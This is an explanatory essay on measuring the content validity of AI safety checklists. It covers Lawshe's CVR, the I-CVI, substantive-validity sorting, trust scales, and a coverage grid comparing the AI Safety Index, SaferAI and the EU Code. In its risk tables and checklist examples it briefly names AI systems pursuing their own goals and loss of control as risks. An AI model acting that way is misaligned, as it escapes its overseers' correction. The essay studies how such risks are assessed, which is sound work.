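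For decades researchers could not check Lawshe's original cut-offs, because neither he nor Lowell Schipper, the colleague who calculated them, published the method. *Recalculation of the Critical Values for Lawshe’s Content Validity Ratio* (Wilson, Pan and Schumsky, 2012) offered replacements, partly because the original cut-off rose oddly from 0.75 for eight judges to 0.78 for nine. Ayre and Scally showed that the rise is correct, because votes come in whole numbers and seven out of eight is a slightly smaller share than eight out of nine. They reproduced Schipper's figures almost exactly. They also found that Wilson and colleagues had left out a standard correction for approximating whole numbers of votes with a smooth curve, which made the replacement cut-offs too low. Without the correction, the cut-off for ten judges is about 0.52, and the outside-testing item would pass.

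Abstentions can also change whether an item passes. Salisbury University's *Calculating CVR* defines N as the number of panel members who responded to the item. Suppose seven experts call outside testing essential, one calls it useful and two leave the question blank. N is then eight, the CVR is 0.75 and the item passes. If the two had chosen "useful", the CVR would have been 0.40 and the item would have failed. Experts may well skip items outside their specialism, so a checklist team should publish the number of answers for each item alongside its CVR.

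### The content validity index

Nurse researchers generally use a different index, which Mary Lynn set out in 1986. Judges rate the relevance of each item on a four-point scale, typically "not relevant", "somewhat relevant", "quite relevant" and "highly relevant". The item-level content validity index, or I-CVI, is the share of judges who choose one of the top two ratings. If eight of ten experts rate the outside-testing item quite or highly relevant, its I-CVI is 0.80. Lynn required unanimity from panels of five or fewer and allowed some dissent on larger ones.

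Some of that agreement could be luck. Polit, Beck and Owen, in *Is the CVI an acceptable indicator of content validity?* (2007), adjusted for this with a modified version of kappa, a family of statistics that subtract chance agreement. If A judges out of N approve the item, then

p_c = [N! / (A!(N − A)!)] × 0.5^N

kappa = (I-CVI − p_c) / (1 − p_c)

The first line gives the probability that exactly A judges would approve the item if each decided by tossing a coin. For eight out of ten this is 45/1,024, or 0.044, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.044)/(1 − 0.044) = 0.79. Researchers commonly call a kappa of 0.74 or more excellent, and Polit, Beck and Owen suggest an I-CVI of at least 0.78, so the item meets both thresholds.

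| Calculation for 8 votes out of 10 | Judges vote for | Result | Cut-off | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVR, exact cut-off | "Essential" | 0.60 | 0.80 | Fail |
| CVR, uncorrected cut-off | "Essential" | 0.60 | 0.52 | Pass |
| I-CVI | "Quite" or "highly relevant" | 0.80 | 0.78 | Pass |
| Modified kappa | "Quite" or "highly relevant" | 0.79 | 0.74 | Pass |

The difference in wording only partly explains why the verdicts differ. The CVR is twice the share of votes minus one, so a CVR of 0.60 and an I-CVI of 0.80 represent the same level of agreement. Lawshe's test requires more agreement than the I-CVI test on a panel of ten, but less on panels of more than 15. A team could therefore choose the more lenient index for its panel size and still report the result accurately.

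Kappa corrects only weakly for chance. When every judge approves an item, kappa is 1 whether the panel has two members or twenty, even though two judges deciding by coin toss would both approve a quarter of the time. When five out of ten approve, which is the average result of coin-tossing, kappa is 0.34, although most readers would expect a chance-corrected statistic to be zero. Kappa therefore offers little protection against chance agreement in very small panels, where such agreement is most likely.

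Researchers also summarise the whole list in a scale-level index, or S-CVI, which they calculate in one of two ways. S-CVI/Ave is the average of the I-CVIs. S-CVI/UA, for "universal agreement", is the share of items that every judge approved. If a checklist has ten items and nine out of ten judges approve each one, its S-CVI/Ave is 0.90 and its S-CVI/UA is zero. In *The content validity index* (2006), Polit and Beck found that nurse researchers were using both methods, and that readers could not always tell which one had produced a published figure. An "S-CVI of 0.90" for an AI checklist would be hard to interpret if the method were not stated.

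### Sorting items between constructs

Judges who rate the outside-testing item only for its relevance to dangerous capabilities cannot record that it fits transparency just as well. James Anderson and David Gerbing proposed a remedy in *Predicting the Performance of Measures in a Confirmatory Factor Analysis* (1991). Judges receive several definitions and a shuffled set of items, and put each item under the definition it fits best. In the demonstration, two groups of 20 undergraduates sorted 35 items among five personality traits. For example, "I take dares just for fun" belonged under thrill-seeking.

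Two figures summarise the results for each item:

p_sa = n_c / N

c_sv = (n_c − n_o) / N

Here n_c is the number of judges who chose the intended construct, and n_o is the number who chose the most popular wrong one. The proportion of substantive agreement, p_sa, ranges from 0 to 1. The substantive-validity coefficient, c_sv, ranges from −1 to +1 and is low when many judges chose the same wrong construct.

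Suppose 20 judges sort the outside-testing item. Eleven put it under "control of dangerous capabilities", eight under "openness to outside scrutiny" and one under "legal compliance". Then p_sa is 0.55 and c_sv is 0.15. All 20 might have rated the item highly relevant to dangerous capabilities if they had seen that definition alone. The sorting task reveals the overlap because each judge has to choose one definition.

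Overlap matters on a checklist because a developer might get credit under two headings for one action, or get credit for controlling danger when it has only shown openness. The team could split the item into one that requires outside testers to have found that the model gives no substantial help with biological weapons, and another that requires the developer to publish the testers' report.

Colquitt, Sabey and colleagues (2019), in *Content Validation Guidelines*, applied the method to all 112 new scales introduced in four leading psychology and management journals between 2010 and 2016. They recruited thousands of working Americans online as judges and tested each scale against two related constructs. For example, they compared a scale on friendship between coworkers with scales on coworker support and satisfaction with coworkers. The average p_sa was 0.79 and the average c_sv was 0.57.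 The worst scale had a c_sv of −0.52, which means that judges usually assigned its items to the wrong construct.

Other judges in the same study used Hinkin and Tracey's method to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each item measured its intended construct and related ones. The average item scored a high 6.1 or so for its own construct but only about 1.6 points lower for related constructs, so judges thought it measured those fairly well too. An expert panel that rated AI checklist items only for relevance to safety would get the equivalent of the 6.1, but no scores for related constructs to compare it with.

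The choice of neighbours affects the result. Colquitt and colleagues class a c_sv of 0.70 as very strong when the neighbours correlate closely with the construct, but only moderate when they correlate weakly. A team could therefore get a high c_sv by asking judges to distinguish safety from something unrelated, such as office catering. Colquitt and colleagues also avoided neighbours that were part of the construct, because a part shouldn't be expected to be distinct from the whole. This complicates the test for AI, where openness to outsiders may be part of safety. The sorting works better between components at the same level.

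The benchmarks from Colquitt and colleagues do not carry over to AI audits. They come from lay judges reading questionnaires about attitudes and behaviour, and the researchers warn against applying them to expert judges. Lay people can easily match a statement about taking dares to a definition of thrill-seeking, but deciding whether a security test belongs under model theft or misuse takes technical knowledge. A team building such a checklist would therefore need experts, and would have no published standard for their results.

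The study also suggests that a questionnaire described as "validated" may not have had its content validated. Of the 56 articles that introduced the questionnaires, 33 reported no content validation, while only one failed to report reliability. Scales whose developers reported some form of content validation scored no better with the new judges than the others. Scales whose developers had used Hinkin and Tracey's method did score higher on most measures, but they came from only seven articles.

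### Scales of users' trust in AI

Researchers have used these techniques on questionnaires about how much people trust AI. Trust is a person's attitude towards a system, and it often doesn't match the system's safety, which concerns what the system does and the harm that follows. Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2025), in *The Trust in AI-Generated Health Advice (TAIGHA) Scale and Short Version (TAIGHA-S)*, mention a ChatGPT user who went to hospital with bromism, a form of poisoning, after following its advice on cutting down salt. High trust in a chatbot like that is a warning sign. Kopka and colleagues also distinguish trust from trustworthiness, which covers properties of the system such as its accuracy, and note that people sometimes follow a tool they don't consider trustworthy.

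Larasati, De Liddo and Motta (2025), in *Human and AI Trust*, built a trust scale for lay users of medical AI and published every expert rating. They drew six influences on trust from earlier research, including perceived reliability and technical competence. They found no others in a survey of 53 people, but a focus group of eight added the user's autonomy and the credibility of the institutions behind the system. They wrote five items for each of the eight influences, and seven experts rated all 40.

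The same ratings could have produced lists of different lengths, depending on the test used. At least five of the seven experts approved 24 of the items, at least six approved 16, and all seven approved only six. A cut-off of 0.70 would therefore keep 24 items, and a cut-off of 0.79 would keep 16. If the ratings had been votes for "essential", only the six unanimous items would have passed Lawshe's test.

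Larasati and colleagues wanted two items for every influence, so their final 16 items were not the 16 with the highest ratings. They kept two that five experts had approved and dropped two that six had approved. This was sensible, because a strict cut-off of 0.79 would have left reliability and technical competence with only one item each. People building an AI safety checklist face the same choice, since keeping only the highest-rated items could remove a whole topic, such as model theft.

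Nine lay people then explained each item in their own words. Some took "appropriate methods" to mean ethical methods, some methods that get the job done, and others the methods a human professional would use. The experts had rated the wording of the technical-competence items as clear. After the interviews, Larasati and colleagues replaced the confusing words "style" and "vendors", but the final scale still includes "appropriate methods". If a safety checklist required "appropriate safeguards", the public would interpret the phrase in similarly varied ways, and auditors probably would too.

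One of their items is about feeling assured because a reputable institution made the system and it must therefore have passed credible regulation. A safety certificate could raise scores on this item without any change to the system. That is acceptable in a measure of trust, but it means that trust scores are not evidence that certified systems are safer.

Kopka and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 60 items about trust and distrust in AI health advice for their scale, TAIGHA. Software then removed near-duplicates and items that did not group consistently by meaning. The remaining 28 all fell into the two intended groups, trust and distrust. But when ten experts rated them for relevance, eight of the items had an I-CVI below 0.80, so sorting the items by meaning had not established that they belonged on the scale.

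Kopka and colleagues dropped those eight items. The remaining 20 had an S-CVI/Ave of 0.90 but an S-CVI/UA of only 0.45, so the team also dropped the ten items with an I-CVI of exactly 0.80. The final ten items had an S-CVI/Ave of 0.99 and an S-CVI/UA of 0.90.

They then gave the scale to 385 people in the UK who had read about a patient's symptoms, chosen what to do, and received advice from an AI. Among those whose first choice differed from the advice, trust scores correlated at 0.37 with switching to the AI's recommendation. An older, general questionnaire about trust in automation correlated at 0.26, so writing items for the specific situation seems to have helped. But despite the new scale's content index of 0.99, its scores accounted for only about 14% of the variation in whether people switched, and switching is safe only if the AI is right.

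### What a near-perfect index can conceal

The same ten experts selected the TAIGHA items and supplied the ratings behind the final S-CVI/Ave of 0.99. Averaging their ratings for all 28 items gives 0.84. The figure rose to 0.90 and then 0.99 as the weaker items were removed, with no new ratings. Kopka and colleagues describe these steps openly, but a reader who saw only the final figure might assume that a panel had rated a finished scale as almost flawless.

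Selection like this raises the average even when no item is better than any other. Suppose each expert had an 84% chance of approving any of the 28 items. About 14 items would then get nine or ten approvals by luck, and their average I-CVI would be 0.93. In the real ratings, nine items won unanimous approval, while chance would produce about five, so the results were not all luck. Still, some of the 0.99 probably is, and only a new panel could show how much. A checklist team that wants to report an index for its final list should have different experts rate it.

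Researchers can also screen items before the experts see them. In *Preliminary Psychometric Scale Development Using the Mixed Methods Delphi Technique*, Dragostinov, Harðardóttir and colleagues developed a scale to measure people's general willingness to trust others. They collected 178 items from existing scales, and six researchers on the team cut these to 47 before 28 experts rated them. Many of the cuts were reasonable, such as dropping an item about politicians' sincerity during campaigns, but the experts had no opportunity to disagree. The team also kept six items in the final 33 on which the experts had not reached consensus. Some were close to the threshold, and others covered distrust, which would otherwise have been underrepresented. These decisions were defensible, but readers shouldn't attribute them to the expert panel.

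Lenient judges are harder to detect. If each expert on a panel of ten approved 90% of items regardless of content, 93% of items would get the eight approvals needed for an I-CVI of 0.80. If the experts rated items "essential" at the same rate, 74% would pass Lawshe's test. The chance corrections don't help, because they assume that a judge with no real opinion approves half the time. Experts reviewing a safety checklist have several reasons to approve more often than that. A colleague wrote the checklist, most of the items will sound worthwhile, and the experts lose nothing by approving them.

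The best way to guard against a panel that approves items too readily is to include some that do not belong. Colquitt and colleagues did this by mixing each scale's items with items from scales that measure related concepts. On an AI checklist, the added items might be "The model responds within two seconds" or "The developer has offices in several countries". If the panel rates these as relevant to safety, its approval of the other items is very little evidence that they belong.

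The I-CVI also hides how strongly the experts support an item, since it counts "quite relevant" and "highly relevant" the same. An item that all ten experts rate "quite relevant" scores 1.00, while an item with nine ratings of "highly relevant" and one of "somewhat relevant" scores 0.90. Ranking items by I-CVI would put the first above the second, though most people would say the second had more support. Publishing the full spread of ratings would solve this. It would not reveal a hazard that no item mentions, because the ratings and all these indices cover only the items on the list. A different panel might also rate the same items differently.

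The largest gap is between "relevant" and "essential". Almost any responsible practice is relevant to AI safety, from publishing test results to training staff, so a long checklist can earn a high index without anyone deciding which failures should stop a release. A regulator that intends to block models without outside testing needs evidence that experts consider such testing essential, but an I-CVI of 0.80 shows only that 80% of the experts rated it relevant.

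Lawshe's question has its own weakness, because judges consider one item at a time. An expert might call outside testing useful but not essential because the developer could test the model just as thoroughly, and then say the same of the developer's tests because outsiders could run them instead. If most of the panel reasoned this way, both items would fail and the checklist would not require anyone to test the model. The team would have to notice the pattern and have the panel rate a new item requiring that someone test the model competently.

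## How can one tell what a checklist leaves out?

A checklist can have a perfect content validity index and still leave out most of what safety requires. Suppose safety means protection against 24 kinds of risk, and a team writes ten items covering only four of them: three items on weapons and cyberattacks, three on other dangerous capabilities, two on AI systems that pursue their own goals, and two on mass disinformation. Ten experts correctly rate every item "highly relevant", so each item has an I-CVI of 1.00, and the S-CVI is 1.00 whichever way the team calculates it. No item measures the other 20 risks, which might include fraud, loss of privacy and emotional dependence on chatbots.

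Filling the gaps would make the index worse. If the team added one item for each missing risk, and eight of the ten experts approved each new item, the average would be

S-CVI/Ave = (10 × 1.00 + 20 × 0.80) / 30 = 0.87

The list that covers all the risks scores 0.87, while the list that covers a sixth of them scores 1.00. A list with only one of the original ten items would also score 1.00.

Researchers sometimes describe the index as if it also measured coverage. *Development and preliminary validation of the Arabic Quality of Life During War* calls it a metric of "relevance and representativeness", but the six experts in that study rated only how relevant each item was. The overall index of 0.82 would be no lower if the scale had left out an important part of life during a war.

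### Definitions and blueprints

To find what a checklist leaves out, a team needs a description of the domain that does not depend on the checklist's items. *COSMIN methodology for evaluating the content validity of patient-reported outcome measures* (Terwee, Prinsen and colleagues, 2018) recommends that reviewers of health questionnaires define the construct, the population and the purpose of measurement, and judge every questionnaire against that definition. For an AI checklist, the definition would state which harms count, which systems the checklist applies to and what decision the result will inform.

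The definition should also list what the team has excluded and why, since readers cannot otherwise tell a decision from an oversight. Stelling and colleagues apply this rule to developers in their SaferAI assessment, which includes a criterion on justifying exclusions. Cohere, for example, left radiological and nuclear risks out of its safety framework, saying that research on their likelihood was immature. Critics may think this a poor reason, but they can dispute it because Cohere stated it. Only three of the twelve companies scored above 10% on this criterion.

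Exam writers turn a definition into a test blueprint, a grid that shows how many questions each topic will get. Terwee and colleagues trace the principle to Messick, who held that every question should relate to an objective of the course and that every part of the course should have at least one question. A blueprint checks both requirements, while relevance ratings check only the first.

An invented blueprint for a checklist of 12 items might look like this:

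| Content area | Tests of the model | Tests of safeguards | Company procedures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Loss of control | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Privacy | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Emotional dependence | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Theft of the model | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The zeros are useful because someone has to justify them. The zero for theft in the first column is reasonable, since testing a model's answers reveals little about how well the company protects the model from theft. The zero for privacy procedures is harder to justify, since a company could have a model that doesn't disclose private information and still let any employee read users' conversations.

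A blueprint also shows how much weight each topic gets. In the AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute averages six domain grades to get each company's overall score, so information sharing counts as much as current harms. Reviewers need not weight the indicators within a domain equally, but if they did, each of the ten information-sharing indicators would contribute 1.7% of the overall score and each of the four on existential safety 4.2%. SaferAI publishes fixed weights, which give 5% of a company's total to covering known risks and another 5% to searching for unknown ones. Figures like these let readers debate whether the proportions are right.

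### Asking what is missing

A blueprint can only include topics that somebody thought of. Developers of health questionnaires therefore begin with open elicitation, asking patients to describe their experience before any items exist. Ideally, they continue until saturation, when new interviews stop producing new ideas. Terwee and colleagues surveyed 159 experts to set the COSMIN standards, and the panel rejected a fixed sample size, partly because it considered saturation more important. A team writing an AI checklist could ask nurses, teachers, security engineers and bereaved families what can go wrong, without showing them a draft.

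Someone then has to sort the answers. Terwee and colleagues warn that patients asked what is missing will usually name something, and that their suggestions may only be variations on existing items or belong to another construct. They ask whether "I have energy" belongs in a measure of fatigue or vitality. Similarly, a panel reviewing an AI safety checklist might propose separate items on jailbreaks, adversarial prompts and evading refusals, which largely overlap.

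Open comments have exposed gaps in the Index. One of its reviewers called the domain on current harms "not a fully representative assessment of current harm". The Future of Life Institute agrees and lists harms that benchmarks do not capture well, including psychosis and self-harm associated with AI, effects on education, concentration of power and environmental costs. It plans to broaden the domain in later editions.

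Once the items are written, the COSMIN standards require a judgment of comprehensiveness separate from the one on relevance. *The Practical and Social Functioning (PSF) scale* rates its own measure, for people with serious mental illness, as relevant and easy to understand, but questions its comprehensiveness because it has no items on newer parts of social life such as social media. Averaging these judgments would have made the doubt easy to miss.

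Even in health research, comprehensiveness gets less attention than it should. *A critical evaluation of the content validity of patient-reported outcome measures*, a review of questionnaires for children with cancer, found that studies investigated comprehensiveness less often than relevance or clarity. In *Content validity of the Chinese version of the PRAP scale*, judges answered four questions about relevance on a four-point scale but only one yes-or-no question about comprehensiveness. That study is still a useful precedent for AI, because professionals fill in the PRAP scale, as they do an AI checklist, and the researchers were able to keep eight of COSMIN's ten standards.

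*Measurement properties of the Danish version of the Awareness and Beliefs about Cancer measure* uses a more informative question. Ten researchers rated how well the items covered each construct, again on a four-point scale, which gave each construct its own index. A panel reviewing an AI checklist could rate every row of a blueprint this way. Experts reviewing the ten-item list above would then give 20 of the 24 risks the lowest mark, but only if they had the 24 risks in front of them.

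### A coverage grid for three AI checklists

A coverage grid compares a checklist with a reference list that other people compiled. *Content validity of mobility measures in arthrogryposis multiplex congenita*, a study of a condition that stiffens the joints from birth, linked four mobility measures to the ICF, the World Health Organization's classification of health and functioning. Mehrotra and colleagues similarly compared definitions of AI trustworthiness with an international standard to see which parts the research covered.

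The MIT AI Risk Repository is a suitable reference list for AI. It sorts risks from the literature into seven domains and 24 subdomains, and MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines each. The grid below compares them with the Index, SaferAI's criteria and the four "specified systemic risks" in the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

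This mapping is original, and none of the organisations has reviewed it. "Yes" means at least one item is mainly about the risk or names it directly. "Part" means an item covers one aspect of the risk, or covers it along with other things. The Index column is based on the summaries of the Index's 37 indicators, and the EU column is based only on the names of the four risks.

| MIT subdomain | AI Safety Index | SaferAI criteria | EU Code's four risks |
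|---|---|---|---|
| **Discrimination and toxicity** | | | |
| Unfair discrimination | Part: fairness benchmark | – | – |
| Toxic content | Yes: benchmarks on harmful behaviour | – | – |
| Unequal performance across groups | Part: fairness benchmark | – | – |
| **Privacy and security** | | | |
| Loss of privacy | Yes: user privacy | – | – |
| Security vulnerabilities and attacks | Part: bug bounties, security plans | Yes: protection against theft and misuse | – |
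| **Misinformation** | | | |
| False or misleading information | Part: honesty benchmark, watermarking | – | – |
| Loss of consensus reality | – | – | – |
| **Malicious actors** | | | |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence | Part: tests for influence operations | Part: manipulation | Part: manipulation |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | Yes: capability tests, military use | Yes: cyber and weapons risks | Yes: cyber and weapons risks |
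| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | Part: misuse benchmark | Part: manipulation | Part: manipulation |
| **Human-computer interaction** | | | |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | Part: record of safety incidents | – | – |
| Loss of human agency | Part: military decisions | – | – |
| **Socioeconomic and environmental harm** | | | |
| Power centralisation | – | – | – |
| Inequality and worse jobs | – | – | – |
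| Devaluation of human effort | – | – | – |
| Competitive dynamics | Part: putting safety before profit | Part: no excuses based on rivals' standards | – |
| Governance failure | Part: positions on safety laws | Part: consulting and informing governments | – |
| Environmental harm | – | – | – |
| **AI system safety** | | | |
| AI pursuing its own goals | Yes: monitoring for misalignment | Yes: loss of control | Yes: loss of control |
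| Dangerous capabilities | Yes: capability tests | Yes: capability thresholds | Yes: cyber, weapons and manipulation |
| Lack of capability or robustness | Part: robustness benchmark | – | – |
| Lack of transparency | Part: interpretability research | – | – |
| AI welfare and rights | – | – | – |
| Multi-agent risks | – | – | – |

The Index has something on 17 of the 24 subdomains, SaferAI on eight and the EU's list on five. Seven subdomains are missing from all three, and four of those concern society or the environment. The other three are the welfare of AI systems, risks from many AI agents interacting, and loss of consensus reality, in which personalised misinformation leaves people without shared facts.

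Some of these cells are debatable. "Loss of control" could count towards loss of human agency as well as towards AI pursuing its own goals. A filled cell may also represent a single weak item, so the grid shows breadth and not depth.

Some provisions have no row because they are deliberately open-ended. The Index has an indicator for major safety incidents, which could involve any kind of harm, but it counts the harm only after it has happened or nearly happened. SaferAI gives credit for looking for risks that nobody has listed. The EU Code requires developers to look for systemic risks beyond the four. Its safety chapter also covers security, but as a safeguard rather than as one of the four risks.

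A checklist can leave out risks that appear in its own sources, as SaferAI's criterion on known risks does. The criterion cites the MIT taxonomy as an example of the literature that a company's framework should cover, but for chatbots it lists only cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and loss of control. Google DeepMind scored 75% on this criterion and was the only company to cover all four. A company could therefore do well on "risks from literature" without mentioning most of the risks in that literature.

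### Gaps that follow the evidence

Checklists leave out some practices that raters consider important but cannot find enough evidence to assess. The Future of Life Institute says that its indicators are a subset of important practices "for which meaningful evidence exists". It gives the protection of model weights as an example of what it cannot assess, because companies rarely disclose how much they invest in it. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The Index instead looks at how companies assess the cybersecurity risks of their models.

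Testing whether a model helps hackers break into a bank reveals almost nothing about whether hackers could steal the model. The Index's reviewers can read what companies promise about security in their safety frameworks, and they gave Google DeepMind credit for linking dangerous capabilities to recognised security levels. SaferAI gave Amazon 74% for nearly three pages of security measures that named the encryption standards, and gave xAI and Naver zero. But both assessments are of written plans, and neither involves anyone trying to break in.

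Choosing items by the available evidence also biases a list towards what companies publish, so it tends to miss what they keep secret, whether for good reasons or bad ones. The Institute adds that the Index may undervalue safety culture because culture is hard to document. Solving either problem would require a different source of evidence, such as auditors with access to the company, rather than more indicators of the same kind.

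Developers' own lists have gaps as well. Nine of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed monitor between two and four areas of risk, mostly without explaining the choice. This would matter less if companies searched systematically for other risks, but none scored above 10% on identifying new kinds of risk before release. The criterion requires a dedicated process with enough time, access and expertise, as well as a separate search by outsiders. Amazon and G42 mention that adversarial testing might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA says it may test for "emerging risks".

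OpenAI did better in an early version of its framework, where it described a workstream for adding new categories of risk and admitted that its list was "almost certainly not exhaustive". Meta scored 75% for monitoring new risks after release. Such monitoring is valuable, but it starts too late to prevent a harm that a model can cause in its first week.

Audits outside this small group of companies also seem to cover safety unevenly. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, screened 4,259 documents and found 58 about audits of system integration (how the parts of an AI system work with each other and with their surroundings). They identified 33 qualities that these audits aim to assess, about seven per document. Technical performance appeared in 40 of the 58 documents (69.0%) and safety in 13 (22.4%).

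These percentages do not describe AI audits in general. Davis and colleagues searched in November 2024 and looked only for integration audits, and about two-thirds of the documents propose or outline an audit without applying one. An audit may also address safety without using the word. Nearly half of the documents assess robustness, for instance, and a fifth assess security. Still, a buyer who hears that an AI system "passed an audit" shouldn't assume that the auditor checked for safety.

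### Items that may not belong

A list can leave out important topics and still include items that have little to do with the construct. Two of the ten information-sharing indicators in the Index are open to this objection. One gives companies credit for completing the Institute's own survey. The other records whether they endorsed the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025, which the Institute organised and which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable.

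The Institute lists both under voluntary cooperation, in a domain meant to show how openly companies share information about their products and risks. The survey fills gaps in the public record, such as the details of whistleblowing policies. A company that answers 35 questions about its safety practices, knowing that the Institute will publish the answers, is more open than one that ignores the survey.

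Even so, the survey item has two weaknesses. It measures a company's willingness to deal with one rater, and a company might refuse that rater while disclosing everything to a regulator. It can also credit a company twice for answering, because the answers provide evidence that can raise its grades in other domains.

The case for the endorsement item is weaker. If uncontrolled superintelligence is the greatest danger, a company's refusal to support a ban may reveal something about its priorities. But the company could oppose this ban because it prefers another policy, such as licensing. Signing also would not change any of its models. Anderson and Gerbing's sorting task would help. Judges could place each item under "safe development", "openness to outsiders" or "agreement with the Institute's policies", and an item that many of them put under the last heading should probably be removed.

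Neither item has much influence on most of the grades. With equal weights, moving one of ten indicators from an F to an A would raise the domain score by 0.4 and the overall score by 0.07, which is enough to change a close ranking. Z.ai, which returned the survey, finished 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which did not. The Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the survey item put Z.ai ahead.

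A checklist item that rewards signing a commitment can also give a company credit for a promise it has already broken. The Institute reports that companies with no published safety framework still gained a little in that domain for signing safety commitments, which one reviewer dismissed as "generic". According to Stelling and colleagues, Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) had committed at the Seoul summit to publish frameworks and had not done so.

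### Narrow lists and imperfect taxonomies

A short checklist does not have to cover everything if the claim it supports is equally narrow. A questionnaire about back pain is not defective because it ignores asthma. Similarly, SaferAI assesses policies on catastrophic risk, so it need not measure unfair hiring tools. Some of the empty rows may also be a poor fit for any checklist applied to a single developer. MIT's researchers note that guardrails on models alone may do little about problems such as market concentration or the replacement of workers, which may need competition policy or labour protections.

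But people have to understand that the claim is narrow, and the name "AI Safety Index" suggests broader coverage than its 37 indicators can justify. A narrow list must also cover its own subject well. The experts in MIT's survey placed power centralisation among the five most severe risks, but none of the three instruments has an item on it. That omission would need an explanation even in a list limited to catastrophic risks, though such a list could leave most of the other rows empty.

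A coverage grid also can't reveal a gap in a checklist if its reference list has the same gap. The MIT taxonomy, for example, may well lack a row for integration faults. Davis and colleagues begin with the two Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Boeing had updated the control software without adequate review, and the pilots lacked training in countering its errors. Something similar could happen in a hospital where one AI system summarises patients' records and another uses the summaries to predict who is in danger. Both could pass their own tests, yet the first might leave out a detail that doctors rarely need but the second depends on.

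The nearest MIT rows, on lack of robustness and on multi-agent risks, cover some of this, but neither requires a test of the connection. Rismani and colleagues, cited by Davis and colleagues, found that more than 57% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and only 3% targeted the full system. A checklist could have an item for every MIT subdomain and still test only the model. A second grid, with the parts of the system as its rows, would reveal that gap.

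The way a taxonomy divides its subject also affects the result. The Index covers all seven of MIT's broad domains at least in part, SaferAI covers four and the EU's list covers two. Across MIT's 24 subdomains, their coverage falls to 71%, 33% and 21% respectively. MIT divides social and environmental harm into six subdomains and privacy and security into two, so a checklist loses more coverage by ignoring the former. A claim such as "covers 90% of AI risks" is therefore meaningless without naming the taxonomy, and a company could choose whichever taxonomy gave its list the highest coverage.

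Comparing a checklist with an incomplete taxonomy can still reveal gaps, such as the lack of an item on privacy. But a checklist that covers every category in the taxonomy may not be complete, because the taxonomy may omit the same topics. Comparing the checklist with a second taxonomy gives more assurance, provided that the two taxonomies did not draw on the same papers.

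## How much does the list depend on who sits on the panel?

The choice of panelists can determine whether an item gets onto a checklist, even if everyone votes honestly. In the earlier example, eight of ten experts called outside testing of a model essential, one vote fewer than Lawshe's test requires. Suppose six of the ten worked for firms that sell such tests and all voted for the item, while the other four split evenly. If the panel had instead included eight people from testing firms and two others, and each group had voted in the same proportions, the item would have received nine votes and passed.

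Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades because panels of clinicians often decide which operations are justified and which indicators measure good care. Their studies aren't about AI, but they show which features of a panel tend to matter.

### How organisers recruit panelists

A random sample of experts would require a list of all the experts, but few subjects have one, and people disagree about who would belong on it. Baker, Lovell and Harris complain in *How expert are the experts?* that the literature on Delphi panels lacks debate about how to define an expert in practice. AI safety has no licence or register that would settle who counts as an expert. A list of its experts might include people who build models, break into them, or study how chatbots affect teenagers.

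Some organisers therefore ask professional societies or colleagues for nominations, which favours people who are already well known. Others use snowballing, in which each recruit suggests more people, and may end up with a circle of acquaintances. Others issue an open call, which attracts people with spare time and strong views. Nasa, Schultz and Battaglini (2026), in *The Same Instrument, Differently Tuned?*, say that Delphi organisers rarely select panelists at random, and warn that some deliberately leave out dissenters.

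In a typical case, Bock, Bammert and colleagues (2025) sent 239 emails through their professional networks to recruit ten people: eight physicians, a physical therapist and a representative of a patients' organisation. They acknowledge in *Development of routine-data-compatible quality indicators for the management of osteoarthritis* that the people who joined were probably unusually motivated.

Inviting people at random does not solve this. Carpenter, Hutchings and colleagues (2007), in *An experimental study of the influence of individual participant characteristics*, drew random samples from national lists of English general practitioners (GPs) and mental health professionals. They invited 5,400 people, but fewer than 9% took part, so the panels consisted of the few who agreed to join.

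### Specialists rating their own procedures

Much of the medical evidence comes from a method that the research organisation RAND developed with the University of California, Los Angeles. Nine panelists read descriptions of patients, called indications, and rate how appropriate a procedure would be for each, from 1 to 9. They rate alone, meet to discuss the results, and rate again.

RAND applied the method to spinal manipulation for low back pain in 1990, using a mixed panel. According to the project leader's account in Dynamic Chiropractic, *The Appropriateness of Spinal Manipulation for Low Back Pain*, the panel had three chiropractors, two orthopaedists, an osteopath, an internist, a neurologist and a family practitioner trained in manipulation. They rated manipulation appropriate for 7% of 1,550 indications, inappropriate for 60% and unclear for the rest. *The Appropriateness of Spinal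 Manipulation for Low-Back Pain* (Shekelle, Adams and colleagues, 1992) then reported the ratings of an all-chiropractor panel.

*Impact of Varying Panel Membership on Ratings of Appropriateness in Consensus Panels* (Coulter, 1995) compared the two panels and found that the chiropractors were more likely to rate an indication as appropriate. But they still rated more indications inappropriate than appropriate, so they weren't simply approving whatever their profession does.

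Two panels of nine are a small sample, but other studies have found similar results. *Effect of panel composition on physician ratings of appropriateness* examined a single mixed panel that rated surgery for abdominal aortic aneurysms, which are dangerous bulges in the body's main artery. Across 782 indications, the vascular surgeons rated appropriateness 5.1 on average, and the other panelists rated it 4.5. The gap was wider for whether surgery was necessary, with averages of 6.8 and 5.8.

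*A systematic review of factors affecting the judgments* (Hutchings and Raine, 2006) covers 22 studies that compared participants within panels and 30 that compared whole panels. Hutchings and Raine found that practitioners who perform a procedure tend to favour it more than those who don't, and that people whose work is subject to performance criteria are more critical of those criteria than outsiders are. They found no clear pattern by country, and little general evidence about any characteristic other than specialty.

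Carpenter and colleagues tested several of their participants' characteristics at once. The 346 participants, in 20 groups, rated four treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome, irritable bowel syndrome and chronic back pain. Profession made the largest difference to the ratings. For chronic fatigue, GPs rated cognitive behavioural therapy about 1.2 points lower on a nine-point scale than mental health professionals did, and antidepressants about 0.3 points higher. Differences by age and sex were smaller and depended on the condition or on the resources participants were told to assume.

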